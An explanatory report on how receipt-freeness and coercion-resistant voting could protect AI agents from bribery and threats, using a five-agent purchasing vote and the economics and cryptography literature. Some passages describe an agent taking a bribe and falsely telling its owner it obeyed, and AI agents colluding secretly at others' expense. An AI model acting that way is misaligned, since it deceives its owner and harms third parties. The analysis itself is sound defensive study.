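# When being unable to prove an action protects AI agents from bribery and extortion

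## What does it mean to be unable to prove an action?

A secret ballot hides a voter's choice from everyone else and also prevents the voter from proving it, even to someone the voter wants to convince. A vote buyer therefore cannot check whether the voter voted as paid to, and a local boss cannot tell who disobeyed. AI agents, meaning programs that use an AI model to act for a person or an organisation, increasingly negotiate and work with one another, and people can try to bribe or threaten them too. An agent that cannot prove what it did might be protected in the same way, but it might also lose worthwhile agreements, because many honest deals depend on the same kind of proof.

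Suppose five companies buy a component together, and each sends an AI agent to choose between two suppliers by majority vote. Each company is its agent's owner, meaning the party the agent acts for. The day before the vote, the supplier with the worse product writes to all five agents and offers to pay any that votes for it.

The offer is a bribe, a payment that depends on what the agent does. If the supplier had instead threatened to harm any agent that voted the other way, that would have been extortion. In both cases the supplier is a coercer, someone who tries to steer an agent with a conditional payment or threat. Researchers often use "coercion" for threats alone. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as changing an agent's incentives by threatening and imposing costs. An agent can be bribed because the money can go to its owner, in which case one company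 profits while the other four get a worse component. It can be threatened because it has things of its own to lose, whether or not it can feel the loss. Smith and colleagues mention its task goals, the tools it depends on and the metrics that measure its performance.

To pay only the agents that obeyed, the supplier has to learn which ones did. It needs a receipt, meaning evidence that convinces someone else of what an agent did. If the organisers publish the five votes with names attached, the supplier has its receipts. If they publish only the total, it usually has to ask the agents how they voted, although a result of five to nil reveals every vote, however secure the ballot box. If the vote splits three to two, an agent's answer is a receipt only if an agent that voted the other way could not give the same answer.

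### Weak and strong secrecy

In *Erosion of the Secret Ballot*, a 2006 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten distinguished two meanings of "secret ballot." Weak secrecy lets voters keep their votes secret if they choose, while strong secrecy keeps votes secret even if voters want to reveal them. Under strong secrecy, voters can still tell people how they voted, but they can't prove it. A vote buyer therefore can't tell an honest voter from a liar and has no reason to pay for what either says.

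A postal ballot is only weakly secret. The voter can fill it in privately, but can also let a vote buyer watch or give the buyer the blank ballot. For this reason, the CITP post concluded that American elections provided only weak secrecy, despite the promise of strong secrecy.

Encryption can leave an electronic vote in the same position. Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, a tutorial on electronic voting, describe a common scheme in which anyone can encrypt a vote with a public key, while only the holder of a matching private key can decrypt it. The voter's computer mixes a random number into each ballot, so that two votes for the same candidate look different. Their worked example uses tiny numbers. The public values are 23, 5 and 8, the vote is for candidate 2, and the random number is 3. The encrypted ballot has two halves, each a remainder after division by 23:

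- 5³ leaves 10
- 5² × 8³ leaves 12

The pair (10, 12) goes onto a public board. With numbers of realistic size, nobody without the private key can recover the vote from the pair.

The agent that cast the ballot can prove how it voted because it knows the random number. Suppose candidate 2 is the supplier paying for the vote. The agent sends it the message "I voted for 2, and my random number was 3". The supplier repeats the calculation, gets (10, 12), and finds that pair on the board. An agent that had voted for 2 could not convincingly claim to have voted for 1, because only the number 3, of the 22 possible random numbers, gives a first half of 10, and with a vote for candidate 1 the second half would then be 7. The random number therefore works as a receipt, and the ballot stays secret only as long as the agent wants it to.

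An agent that can choose whether to delete its random number is still exposed, because the supplier can announce that it will pay only agents that kept theirs, or punish those that didn't. Optional secrecy generally has this weakness, because choosing it reveals something. A reader of the CITP post gave the example of a place where postal voting is normal. A cautious voter there can still fill in the ballot privately and take it to the election office, but if the rest of the family votes together at home, they will suspect the person who doesn't join them.

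The agent in this example lacks what cryptographers call receipt-freeness. A voting system is receipt-free if an agent cannot prove how it voted, even when it wants to. Coercion resistance is a stronger property, which also requires that the agent can do as it prefers while seeming to obey someone who gives it instructions and demands its keys.

### A protection that works by taking a power away

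The idea comes from economics and predates electronic voting. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. A footnote lists devices that protect people from threats in this way. Police officers carry numbered traffic tickets that they cannot erase, so an officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver is protected from the driver's threats. A time lock on a bank vault makes it pointless to threaten the staff. Yale did not let instructors change a course grade after recording it. The list also includes the mandatory secret ballot.

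The vault lock and the grading rule protect people by making them unable to do what the threatener wants. A secret ballot instead protects voters by making them unable to prove how they voted, though they can still vote for either side.

A few years later, Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that what protects the voter is "not alone the secrecy, but the mandatory secrecy". A voter who may reveal the vote can sell it, and for the same reason can be coerced. If the voter has no way to prove how they voted, any punishment would have no connection with the actual vote, so there is no point in threatening it. The same applies to the five agents. An agent that cannot prove it obeyed can neither collect the bribe nor escape a threat by obeying.

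A secret ballot protects voters only if they believe it is secret. Freedom to Tinker's *Soft Coercion and the Secret Ballot* gives the hypothetical example of Big Johnny, a powerful man in a small town who wants the mayor re-elected. A rumour spreads that he can tell how people vote. He makes no threats and may have no way of telling, but the rumour still pushes votes towards the mayor. An AI agent that wrongly believed its ballot was visible would presumably be open to the same pressure, so its designers would have to convince both the agent and the coercer that the ballot is secret.

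### Proof of what an agent did and of what it will do

A receipt is proof of a past action, but the supplier could also ask the agent, before the vote, to prove what it is going to do.

This is hard for people, and Schelling's essay is largely about how they manage it. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He is now better off walking away than paying $17,000, and a seller who sees the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A commitment like this binds one's own future action, and it is useful only if others can see that it binds. If the seller never hears about the bet, the buyer loses flexibility and gains nothing. The bet also fails if the seller can find the third party and persuade him to cancel it.

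A human voter can hardly make a commitment of this kind to a vote buyer, because the voter enters the booth alone and can break any promise there. An AI agent may be in a different position, because it is a program that others may be able to inspect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A player can then submit a rule such as "cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will cooperate", and the other side can check that the program contains it.

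Suppose the organisers of the contract vote install a ballot box that leaves no receipts. If the supplier can read an agent's program, knows that only this program will cast the agent's vote, and knows what information the program will have, the supplier can work out the vote in advance without a receipt. So a design that removes proof of past actions may do little to protect an agent if proof of future actions remains.

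The reverse case is less worrying but should still be kept separate. An agent might have a signed record of every vote it has cast, which proves that it obeyed last time, but have no way to bind itself to future votes, so it can only promise to obey next time.

Coercers also need commitments. A supplier that threatens to cut off deliveries would usually hurt itself by doing so, so the agents have reason to doubt that it would. Schelling observed that threats, like promises, need evidence to back them. In the simplest kind of bribe or threat, then, the agent has to believe what the coercer says it will do, and the coercer has to believe what the agent says it has done.

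### Who the proof has to convince

So far, only the supplier, who has no vote, has asked for proof. Two other parties also have an interest in it, often for good reasons.

A company that owns an agent and tells it to vote for the better product will want to know whether it did. Ordinary voters have no owner, so nobody minds that a polling booth hides their votes from everyone. An agent that can prove nothing to anyone can take a bribe, vote for the worse supplier, and tell its owner that it voted as instructed. The voting analogy is weaker here because strong secrecy protects the agent from the supplier but also protects a corrupt or faulty agent from its owner.

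Another party that might want proof is the counterpart, an agent with which the first agent deals directly. Two of the five might want to trade favours over several contracts, and each would like to see that the other kept its side. *Rethinking Secret Ballots in the Age of the Internet*, Davies's Stanford lecture slides arguing for open voting, lists the loss of such trades among the costs of secrecy, along with the loss of voters' accountability for their choices.

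Outside parties include both a supplier offering a bribe and a court or regulator with a legitimate reason to ask. A coercer could also be an insider, since any of the five companies could try to bribe the other four agents.

If an agent gives its owner a record of its vote that would convince anyone who reads it, then anyone who obtains the record has proof of how the agent voted. A claim that an agent can or cannot prove its vote is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom.

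### A vote swap as a Prisoner's Dilemma

The trade between two agents shows what is at stake when proof disappears. Suppose two contracts come up on the same day, one for steel and one for paint. The owner of one agent cares mainly about steel, the owner of the other about paint, and the two agents promise to back each other's favourite. To cooperate is to keep the promise and to defect is to break it. With the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues use (the agent's own payoff comes first in each cell), the situation looks like this:

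| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a deal that both sides want but neither can trust. An agent that breaks its promise gets 3 instead of 2 if the other agent keeps its promise, and 0 instead of −1 if the other breaks it. Defecting gets an agent one more point in either case, so both defect and get 0, although both could have had 2 by keeping their promises.

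Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because each agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. The calculation changes if one agent's choice can affect the other's, which requires the other agent to learn something reliable about that choice.

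Whether it is good for the two agents to reach 2 and 2 depends on how the swap affects everyone else. If it gives each owner what it cares about without harming the other three companies, it is a good deal. If it leaves those companies with bad steel and bad paint, it is collusion, which Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe as secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others. The table is the same in both cases. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in this game to represent collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another.

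### Signatures, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

Software has ways of producing proof that a voter in a booth does not, and three of them matter most here.

A digital signature is data that only the holder of a private key can attach to a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2023, the recipient can also use the signature as evidence to a third party that the signer produced it. If an agent signs its vote and can show both the vote and the signature, it has a receipt for how it voted.

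A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a mathematical statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. NIST gives the example of proving that one knows the private key for a public key. In the contract vote, the supplier only wants to know how the agent voted. The agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its encrypted ballot contains a vote for the supplier without revealing its random number.

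Secure hardware is a protected part of a computer that can run a program shielded from the rest of the machine. It can also issue a signed statement of which program it is running, which is called remote attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document from the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of a bank whose system refuses to deal with another system until it has evidence that the other is in a good state. A supplier could similarly demand evidence of which program will cast a voting agent's vote before offering any money.

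## Why do bribes and threats depend on proof?

A supplier that tries to buy votes will often have some evidence of how an agent voted, but not proof. It might see a leaked log that contains errors, or infer the vote from how the agent negotiates afterwards. Weaker evidence makes a bribe more expensive, and a short calculation shows by how much. The calculation is original to this report, but it uses the same algebra as textbook models of paying a worker whose effort the employer cannot see.

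### The price of a bribe

Suppose an agent's owner loses c if the agent obeys the supplier, and the agent cares only about its owner's average gain or loss. The supplier promises to pay b if its evidence indicates that the agent obeyed. Let p be the chance of such evidence when the agent did obey, and r the chance of it when the agent did not. On average, the owner then gets:

- p × b − c if the agent obeys
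- r × b if it disobeys, because the supplier sometimes pays by mistake

Obeying is at least as good as disobeying when (p − r) × b is at least c. The difference p − r is the distinguishing gap, δ, which measures how much likelier the supplier is to conclude that an agent obeyed when it did obey than when it did not. (Cryptographers use a stricter definition, which allows for an agent doing its best to mislead the coercer.) So a bribe works only if

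b ≥ c/δ

Suppose c = 10 and the evidence is right with probability q whichever way the agent voted. Then p = q, r = 1 − q, and δ = 2q − 1.

| Chance that the evidence is right (q) | Gap (δ) | Smallest bribe that works | Average payment to an agent that obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 100 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | none |

The average payment is lower than the promised bribe because the evidence sometimes fails to show that an agent obeyed when it did. In the bottom row, the evidence is no better than a coin toss. An agent would collect the money equally often however it voted, so no bribe, whatever its size, gives it a reason to change its vote.

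There is also a limit to what the supplier can sensibly spend. It needs three of the five votes, so if the contract would bring it a profit of 60, it can spend an average of 20 per vote. It reaches that limit when its evidence is right two times in three. With less accurate evidence, the bribes would cost more than the contract is worth. Imperfect secrecy can therefore still stop bribery when the prize is small. But if the profit were 3,000 and each agent's owner still lost only 10, evidence that was right 50.3% of the time would be enough to make bribery worthwhile.

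The agent's decision depends on what it believes δ to be, so an agent that wrongly thinks the evidence is right three times in four will obey for a bribe of 20.

Organisers can also make bribery harder by changing c. In *Making corruption harder*, Ortner and Chassang model a criminal who can bribe an investigator to destroy evidence. If the investigator's employer randomises the investigator's incentives, the criminal does not know how large a bribe the investigator would need. If the bribe needed is equally likely to be 10 or 20, for example, an offer of 10 fails half the time and an offer of 20 is more than necessary half the time. Ortner and Chassang find that randomising can help, but whether it is the best policy depends on facts the employer cannot observe.

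### Threats with poor evidence

The same calculation applies to a threat. Suppose the supplier imposes a penalty t on any agent that its evidence marks as disobedient. An agent that obeys loses c and is still penalized with probability 1 − p, while one that disobeys is penalized with probability 1 − r. Obeying is at least as good as disobeying when t is at least c/δ, so the smallest penalties that work are again 10, 20 and 100.

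A threat costs the supplier much more when its evidence is less reliable. With perfect evidence, a threat that works costs nothing, because every agent obeys and the supplier punishes no one. If the evidence is right three times in four (q = 0.75), the supplier has to punish a quarter of the agents that obeyed, and at q = 0.55 it has to punish 45% of them. If every 10 of harm costs the supplier 5 in lost sales, the threat costs an average of 2.5 per obedient agent at q = 0.75 and 22.5 at q = 0.55.

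Poor evidence also damages the supplier's credibility. If the threat works on all five agents, the supplier knows that any sign of disobedience is a mistake, so carrying out the threat means spending resources to hurt an agent that obeyed. If it lets that agent off, disobedient agents can expect the same leniency, and the threat loses its force. To keep the threat credible, the supplier has to commit to punishing agents it believes are innocent.

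Threats also leave agents worse off than bribes do. At q = 0.55, whether or not it obeys, an agent facing the smallest bribe that works gains 45 on average, while one facing the smallest threat that works loses 55. A threatened agent therefore has a strong reason to look for a way out, such as telling the organisers.

### The two links that every threat needs

A threat therefore depends on the coercer being able to see what the victim does and the victim being able to see that the coercer is committed to the threat. Schelling's bargaining essay describes ways to prevent either.

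A threat must depend on something the coercer can see. If the coercer cannot see the act it cares about, it may be able to penalise a related one. Schelling's example is a penalty for carrying weapons instead of for using them. A supplier that cannot see votes could punish any agent that refuses to hand over its random number, or could make payment depend on who wins the contract. Hiding the vote is therefore not enough if another visible act reveals it.

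Schelling listed several ways a coercer can make a threat believable even when carrying it out would hurt the coercer too. The coercer can stake its reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party, or delegate the threat to someone whose pay depends on carrying it out. It can also divide one large threat into many small ones. A donor country may be unwilling to end all its aid over a misuse of funds, but it can cut a little for each misuse, and the first few cuts make the threat of later ones believable.

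A potential victim can break this link by being impossible to reach. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. Schelling suggested a "perhaps impractical" law that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for a ransom. The victim has to be out of reach before the coercer commits to a threat. If a voting agent starts ignoring its messages only after the supplier has publicly committed to its threat, the agent will suffer the punishment.

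Some of the other defences on his list carry over easily to software. A victim can act irrevocably before the threat arrives, as an agent could by casting a vote that it cannot change. Employers can rotate watchmen or assign them in random pairs, which makes them harder to bribe or threaten. The organisers of the contract vote could similarly draw the voting agents at random from a larger pool just before the vote.

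### Why it doesn't help to let agents stay silent

A mandatory secret ballot cuts the link from the victim to the coercer. Optional secrecy does not, because people draw conclusions from silence.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published the general argument in 1981. Suppose sellers have goods whose quality runs from 1 to 10, with each level equally common. Sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 5.5, so sellers with quality 6 or more would do better by proving it. Buyers would then know that silent sellers had quality 5 or less and would pay them only 3, so sellers at 4 and 5 would prove their quality too. The average among the rest would fall to 2, and sellers at 3 would do the same. This process, which economists call unravelling,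 would continue until the only silent sellers were those with the worst goods, who have nothing to gain from proof.

With votes, the process takes one step. Once the supplier threatens every agent that does not prove it obeyed, only disobedient agents stay silent, so δ is 1.

Unravelling requires that everyone knows the proof exists and that showing it is easy. If some agents have lost their random numbers, an agent that stays silent may still have obeyed. However, the formula implies that unreliable receipts are not a partial defence against every coercer.

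Suppose 30% of agents lose their random numbers by accident, and no agent can fake one. An obedient agent can then prove its obedience 70% of the time and a disobedient agent never can, so δ is 0.7 and the smallest bribe rises from 10 to about 14.3. But the briber pays only 70% of the agents that obey, so its average cost is still 10 per obedient agent. An extorter is worse off, because it has to punish the 30% of obedient agents that cannot prove they obeyed.

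Suppose instead that every obedient agent has a receipt and 30% of disobedient agents can produce a convincing fake. The gap is again 0.7 and the smallest bribe is again 14.3, but the briber now pays it every time, so its average cost does go up. The extorter never has to punish an obedient agent. Missing receipts are therefore a problem mainly for extorters, and fake receipts mainly for bribers. If every disobedient agent can produce a perfect fake, δ is zero and neither kind of coercion works.

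### Winning a vote while paying nothing

The calculations so far assume that an agent's owner loses 10 whenever the agent obeys. In a vote, though, most of the loss comes from the result, which a single ballot seldom decides. A briber that can see every vote can exploit this to get the result it wants while paying almost nothing.

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described one version, which he credited to Andrew Miller. It targets SchellingCoin, a scheme in which strangers vote on whether a statement is true and everyone who votes with the majority earns a reward, P. The designers hoped that voters would be honest because each would expect the others to be. The attacker wants a false statement to win. It promises that if the statement loses, it will pay P plus a little more (epsilon) to everyone who voted "true". If the statement wins, it will pay nothing. With a reward of 10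 and an extra 1, a voter faces these payoffs:

| | Most others vote "false" | Most others vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "false" (honest) | 10 | 0 |
| Vote "true", no bribe on offer | 0 | 10 |
| Vote "true", bribe on offer | 11 | 10 |

Without the bribe, a voter earns the most by voting as the others do. With the bribe, a voter earns more by voting "true" whatever the others do, getting 11 instead of 10 if the attack fails and 10 instead of 0 if it succeeds. The voter therefore doesn't have to believe that the attack will succeed. If all the voters follow their interest, the false statement wins and the attacker owes nothing.

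The attacker must be able to pay, and the voters must believe that it will. Buterin suggested that the attacker could use a contract on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs able to hold and pay out money. The contract would bind the attacker to its promise, a commitment that human coercers often lack. The contract must also be able to check who voted "true", the answer the attacker wants. If it could check only the vote total, honest voters could claim the bribe too. When the truth won, they would collect 21 while those who voted "true" got 11, so nobody would have a reason to change an honest vote. Hiding the ballots would not be enough to keep votes secret in SchellingCoin, because it rewards people according to their votes, and anyone who can see who received a reward can tell how that person voted.

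Buterin also considered defences that leave the votes visible. Voters could put down large deposits and lose them if they vote with the minority, an idea he attributed to Paul Sztorc. The attack would still work, but the attacker would have to show that it could pay more than the deposits. Alternatively, voters could try to exploit the attacker: 49% would vote "true" to collect the bribe, while the other 51% made sure that the correct answer won. This arrangement is unstable because each voter in the 51% would earn more by switching.

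The same trick applies to Bitcoin mining as well as to votes on facts. Miners chose which of two competing versions of the transaction record to extend, and at the time earned 25 bitcoins if their version won. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins to anyone who backed its version if that version lost. Buterin acknowledged that Bitcoin had survived despite this weakness, and thought altruism might be part of the reason.

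Some real voters have resisted such offers. Kleros, a project that pays online jurors to settle disputes, ran a pilot in which jurors decided whether images showed a "doge", the dog from a well-known internet joke. Their votes were publicly visible as soon as they cast them, and attackers offered them bribes of this type. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* reports "a fair amount of resistance". This is weak evidence about votes with serious money at stake, because it is a company's account of its own system and the jurors were only judging pictures of dogs. Resistance matters because the attack is free only if it succeeds. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that failure is very expensive for the briber, and that some voters will stay honest or never hear of the offer. If 50 of 101 voters take the bribe in the example above and the truth wins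 anyway, the attacker owes 550.

A similar bribe works on the five purchasing agents, even though they earn no reward for agreeing with one another. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, analysed committees whose members all dislike a proposal and lose if it passes. Each company in the contract vote loses 10 if the worse supplier wins, so under his scheme that supplier offers every agent one cent for its vote, plus 10 if that vote is decisive.

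If the other four agents split two against two, an agent's vote for the worse supplier costs its company 10 and brings in 10.01. If they split any other way, its vote doesn't change the result, but voting for the worse supplier still brings in a cent. Each agent therefore does better by voting for the worse supplier, however the others vote. All five do so, and because the result is five to nil, no single vote is decisive. The supplier pays five cents in total, and the companies lose 50 between them. If one company had made the decision alone, the supplier would have had to pay it at least 10, so here a committee is far cheaper to corrupt than one of its members.

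Secrecy makes this scheme impossible, because the supplier cannot tell whose vote was decisive or even who voted for it. According to Dal Bó, a briber that sees only the result has to compensate a bare majority in full, which here means paying three agents 10 each. This raises the total cost from 0.05 to 30, but a supplier that stands to gain more than 30 would still pay. A plain offer of 10 for each of three visible votes would also cost 30. The original scheme costs so little only because each payment depends on how everyone voted.

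Dal Bó found that the scheme also fails if the decision has to be unanimous, because every vote for the proposal is then decisive. It fails too if members can make binding contracts to reward one another for voting against the proposal. Public voting can be a better defence than secret voting when members answer to someone who can judge their votes and remove them for bad ones, because each member then has a personal reason to refuse the bribe. In his three-member model, secret voting costs the briber more unless the loss from being removed is at least twice the loss from the bad decision itself. An owner that watches its agent closely and punishes bad votes severely might therefore prefer public voting.

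### Protecting whistleblowers with noise

A complaint is harder to hide than a vote. A ballot can hide individual votes because only the total matters, but someone has to act on a complaint, and that may reveal who made it. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) model this problem with three parties, such as a company's head office, a manager who may be misbehaving, and a worker who could report it. The manager threatens to retaliate against the worker if head office intervenes.

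If head office intervenes only when the worker complains, every intervention proves to the manager that the worker complained. The manager can therefore threaten to punish the worker specifically for complaining. If the threat works, the worker says nothing and the manager never has to carry it out. A head office that responds too readily to complaints therefore stops receiving them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that head office has to make its response noisy, so that it sometimes intervenes without a complaint.

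If head office intervenes in 20% of cases where nobody has complained, the manager must either punish one in five workers who kept quiet or drop the threat. These interventions make obedient workers look disobedient, the kind of error that hurts an extorter most.

Boudreau, Chassang and two other economists tested a related method, called hard garbling, in a large Bangladeshi garment company. According to a CEPR research note, the survey records every report of harassment but also changes some "no" answers to reports. A worker whose file shows a complaint can then truthfully say that it may have come from the computer. The experiment covered 2,245 workers, according to the team's article on VoxDev. Some answered direct questions, and others answered with this protection. According to the team's paper, *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, garbling raised the reported rate of physical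 harassment by 290%, from 1.5% to roughly 6%. The rate rose by 271% for sexual harassment, from 1.8% to roughly 7%, and by 45% for threatening behaviour, from 9.9% to about 14%.

The noise makes individual complaints unreliable and the overall estimate less precise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers report harassment and the survey switches 20% of the other 900 answers, so it records 280 complaints. The company knows the switching rate, so it can estimate that about 10% of its workers reported harassment. But only 100 of the 280 recorded complaints are real, so it cannot safely discipline a manager based on one of them. If a separate random draw decides whether to switch each answer, the company also needs 3.5 times as many workers to estimate the rate as accurately as it could from honest answers to a direct question. The survey adds noise because workers who fear retaliation don't answer a direct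 question honestly.

Laboratory tests broadly support hard garbling. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, found that it did better than direct questions. An older technique, randomised response, leaves the noise to the respondents, for example by asking them to toss a coin in private and answer "yes" if it lands heads. In theory a frightened respondent would ignore the coin and answer "no", but the technique worked better than the researchers expected. The experiments also showed a small but lasting bias, because some people used the protection to make false accusations.

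With only five agents, this kind of noise would be a poor way to protect a vote. There are too few votes for the errors to average out, so a single switched ballot could give the contract to the worse supplier. A voting system has to keep each vote hidden while still counting it exactly.

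## What do receipt-freeness and coercion resistance guarantee?

A polling station uses a curtain and a box of identical slips to keep votes secret and countable. An online vote has neither, and the voter's own computer holds data, such as the random number in the earlier example, that can prove how they voted. Before cryptographers could build a substitute for the curtain and box, they had to define exactly what a voter should be unable to prove.

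### Receipt-freeness

Benaloh and Tuinstra introduced receipt-freeness in 1994, in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*. A system is receipt-free only if voters can't prove how they voted, even when they want to and cooperate with the coercer. Someone who is selling a vote, for example, won't delete the random number and may follow the buyer's instructions from the start.

Receipt-free voting systems are easy to get wrong. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) reports that Hirt and Sako later showed that Benaloh and Tuinstra's own scheme was not receipt-free, and that Okamoto found his first scheme wasn't either.

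Deniable encryption protects an agent only if the coercer turns up after the vote. It lets the sender of an encrypted message later invent a false random number that makes the message seem to contain something else, so an agent that had voted for candidate 1 could "prove" that it had voted for candidate 2. But a supplier that comes before the vote can choose the random number itself. In the earlier example, it would tell the agent to vote for candidate 2 with the number 3, work out that the ballot must be (10, 12), and pay only if that pair appears on the board. An agent that voted differently would have posted a different pair, so the supplier would not pay, whatever the agent claimed afterwards.

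According to Juels and colleagues, the same trick breaks a scheme in which a smartcard proves to the voter that it has behaved correctly. The voter asks the card an unpredictable question, and the card's answer convinces the voter. If the coercer picks the question in advance and makes the voter ask it, the answer convinces the coercer too.

### Why a count that anyone can check tends to create receipts

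Voters also need to know that the organisers counted honestly. Keeler and Smyth call an election universally verifiable if anyone can check that the outcome matches the collected ballots, and individually verifiable if voters can check that the organisers collected their own ballots.

Universal verifiability conflicts with receipt-freeness. The following informal argument for why is original to this report. Suppose the organisers publish each encrypted ballot beside the name of the agent that cast it, and anyone can check the total against this list. Each published ballot must then stand for one particular vote, or the total could not be checked. An agent that has kept everything it used to make its ballot therefore has a receipt, like the random number in the earlier example. *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems* (Küsters and Müller, 2017) cites one formal definition of universal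 verifiability from *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes*, by Chevallier-Mames and colleagues.

A voting scheme can avoid this argument in two ways. The organisers can help make the ballot by adding random numbers that the agent never learns. Or they can remove the names, so that an agent can explain a ballot but cannot show that the ballot was its own or that it was counted. Either way, some communication between the agent and the organisers has to be hidden from the coercer. Nearly all voting schemes that try to be both verifiable and receipt-free rely on a private channel at some stage. Keeler and Smyth argue that an election can be both secret and verifiable, but their definition of secrecy concerns what other people can learn about a vote, and they treat receipt-freeness separately.

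### Three attacks that need no receipt

Juels and colleagues pointed out that a coercer can benefit without learning how anyone voted. They listed three attacks that work even on a receipt-free system.

A coercer can force people to vote at random, for example by making them pick the first item in a list that the system has shuffled and encrypted. Even if neither the coercer nor the voter learns which candidate received the vote, it probably wasn't the voter's favourite. A Republican attacker could gain by doing this to voters in a strongly Democratic district. In the contract vote, if three agents favour the rival product and two favour the supplier's, forcing one of the three to vote at random gives the supplier an even chance of winning.

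A coercer can also order people not to vote. Most receipt-free schemes check each voter's identity when the ballot arrives, so the coercer can see who voted. The supplier could order the three hostile agents to abstain, check the list of voters, and win by two votes to zero.

Finally, a coercer can demand a voter's private key after registration, test it against the public key, and vote in the voter's place. An agent that sends the supplier its key doesn't need to prove how it voted, because the supplier casts the vote.

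Juels and colleagues therefore defined coercion resistance as receipt-freeness plus protection against all three attacks, even if the coercer controls some of the officials who count the votes.

### Voting with a false credential

Their solution is to let voters hand over a key that doesn't work. The system must then accept ballots made with false keys and discard them later, without revealing whose they were. In the contract vote, the steps would be as follows:

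1. The organisers give each agent a credential, which is a long random number. They publish a voter roll that lists each agent's name beside an encrypted copy of its credential.
2. If the supplier demands an agent's credential, the agent makes up another random number and hands that over. The supplier can't test it, because the roll contains only encrypted credentials.
3. To vote, the agent encrypts its choice and its real credential and posts both anonymously. It adds zero-knowledge proofs that it knows what it encrypted and that its choice is one of the candidates. The supplier can post a ballot too, using the false credential, and the two ballots look alike.
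4. Several talliers, who each hold part of the decryption key, discard ballots with faulty proofs. If two ballots contain the same credential, they keep only one. They find such pairs with a joint calculation that reveals whether two encrypted values are equal and nothing else about them.
5. The talliers shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots and the roll, so that nobody can trace an entry back to an agent.
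6. They use the same equality test to compare the credential in each ballot with those on the roll, and drop every ballot that has no match.
7. They decrypt the remaining votes and publish the total with a proof that it is correct.

The supplier can now cast a vote with the agent's fake credential, but the talliers will drop it. The supplier can't enforce an order to abstain or to vote at random, because it can't tell whether the agent has also voted with its real credential. The agent can still open a ballot on the board and show that it contains a vote for the supplier, but it can't show that the credential inside is real.

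Step 6 leaks how many ballots had false credentials, which would be a serious problem with only five agents. If the supplier casts one ballot with the credential it received, and the talliers drop exactly one ballot, the supplier knows the agent cheated it. Juels and colleagues note that the authorities, or anyone else, can hide this by posting extra ballots with invalid credentials.

That may not be enough, because in 2024 Cortier, Gaudry and Yang found a statistical attack that uses information the scheme leaks when people vote more than once. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) reports that the attack also works on the faster versions other researchers had built, and that the known repair needs more computation than the original scheme.

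The original scheme is already slow, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of voters. With five ballots and five names on the roll, finding duplicates takes at most 10 comparisons and checking the ballots against the roll takes at most 25. With a million of each, the total is about 1.5 trillion. Juels and colleagues considered their scheme practical only for small elections, but a vote by a committee of agents would usually be small.

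The assumptions are a bigger obstacle for AI agents than the cost:

- The coercer must not be able to observe registration or obtain a record of it afterwards, and the registrar must be honest. Juels and colleagues suggest registering by post or in person.
- Voters need an anonymous way to cast their ballots. This applies to any coercion-resistant system, because a coercer who can see who voted can punish people for voting. An agent that always connects from its owner's server would need some way to hide where its ballot came from.
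- A majority of the talliers must be honest, since a dishonest majority could decrypt the credentials.
- The coercer must not be constantly looking over the voter's shoulder or monitoring their hard drive. If the supplier can read an agent's memory, it can find the real credential there.

### How much the result itself reveals

Juels and colleagues define their security goal as a game. A coin toss decides whether a targeted voter gives the coercer a false credential and votes, or gives the coercer the real one and doesn't vote. The coercer then guesses which happened. The system meets the goal if the coercer guesses at most negligibly better than someone who sees only the final count.

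The final count alone can reveal how someone voted, however good the cryptography. If a coercer knows that one voter prefers the Democrat and that everyone else will vote Republican, a single Democratic vote exposes that voter. Juels and colleagues concluded that protection depends on the coercer being uncertain about how others will vote.

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2011), in *Verifiability, Privacy, and Coercion-Resistance*, use a definition that measures the danger. They imagine a coercer who demands full control, so that an obedient voter merely passes messages between the coercer and the voting system. A system is δ-coercion-resistant if the voter has an alternative strategy that meets two conditions:

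- The voter almost certainly achieves their own goal, such as voting for a particular candidate.
- Whatever method the coercer uses, Pr(coercer concludes "obeyed" | voter obeyed) − Pr(coercer concludes "obeyed" | voter used the alternative) is at most δ, plus a negligible amount.

This is the distinguishing gap from the bribery formula, except that the disobedient voter now does everything possible to look obedient.

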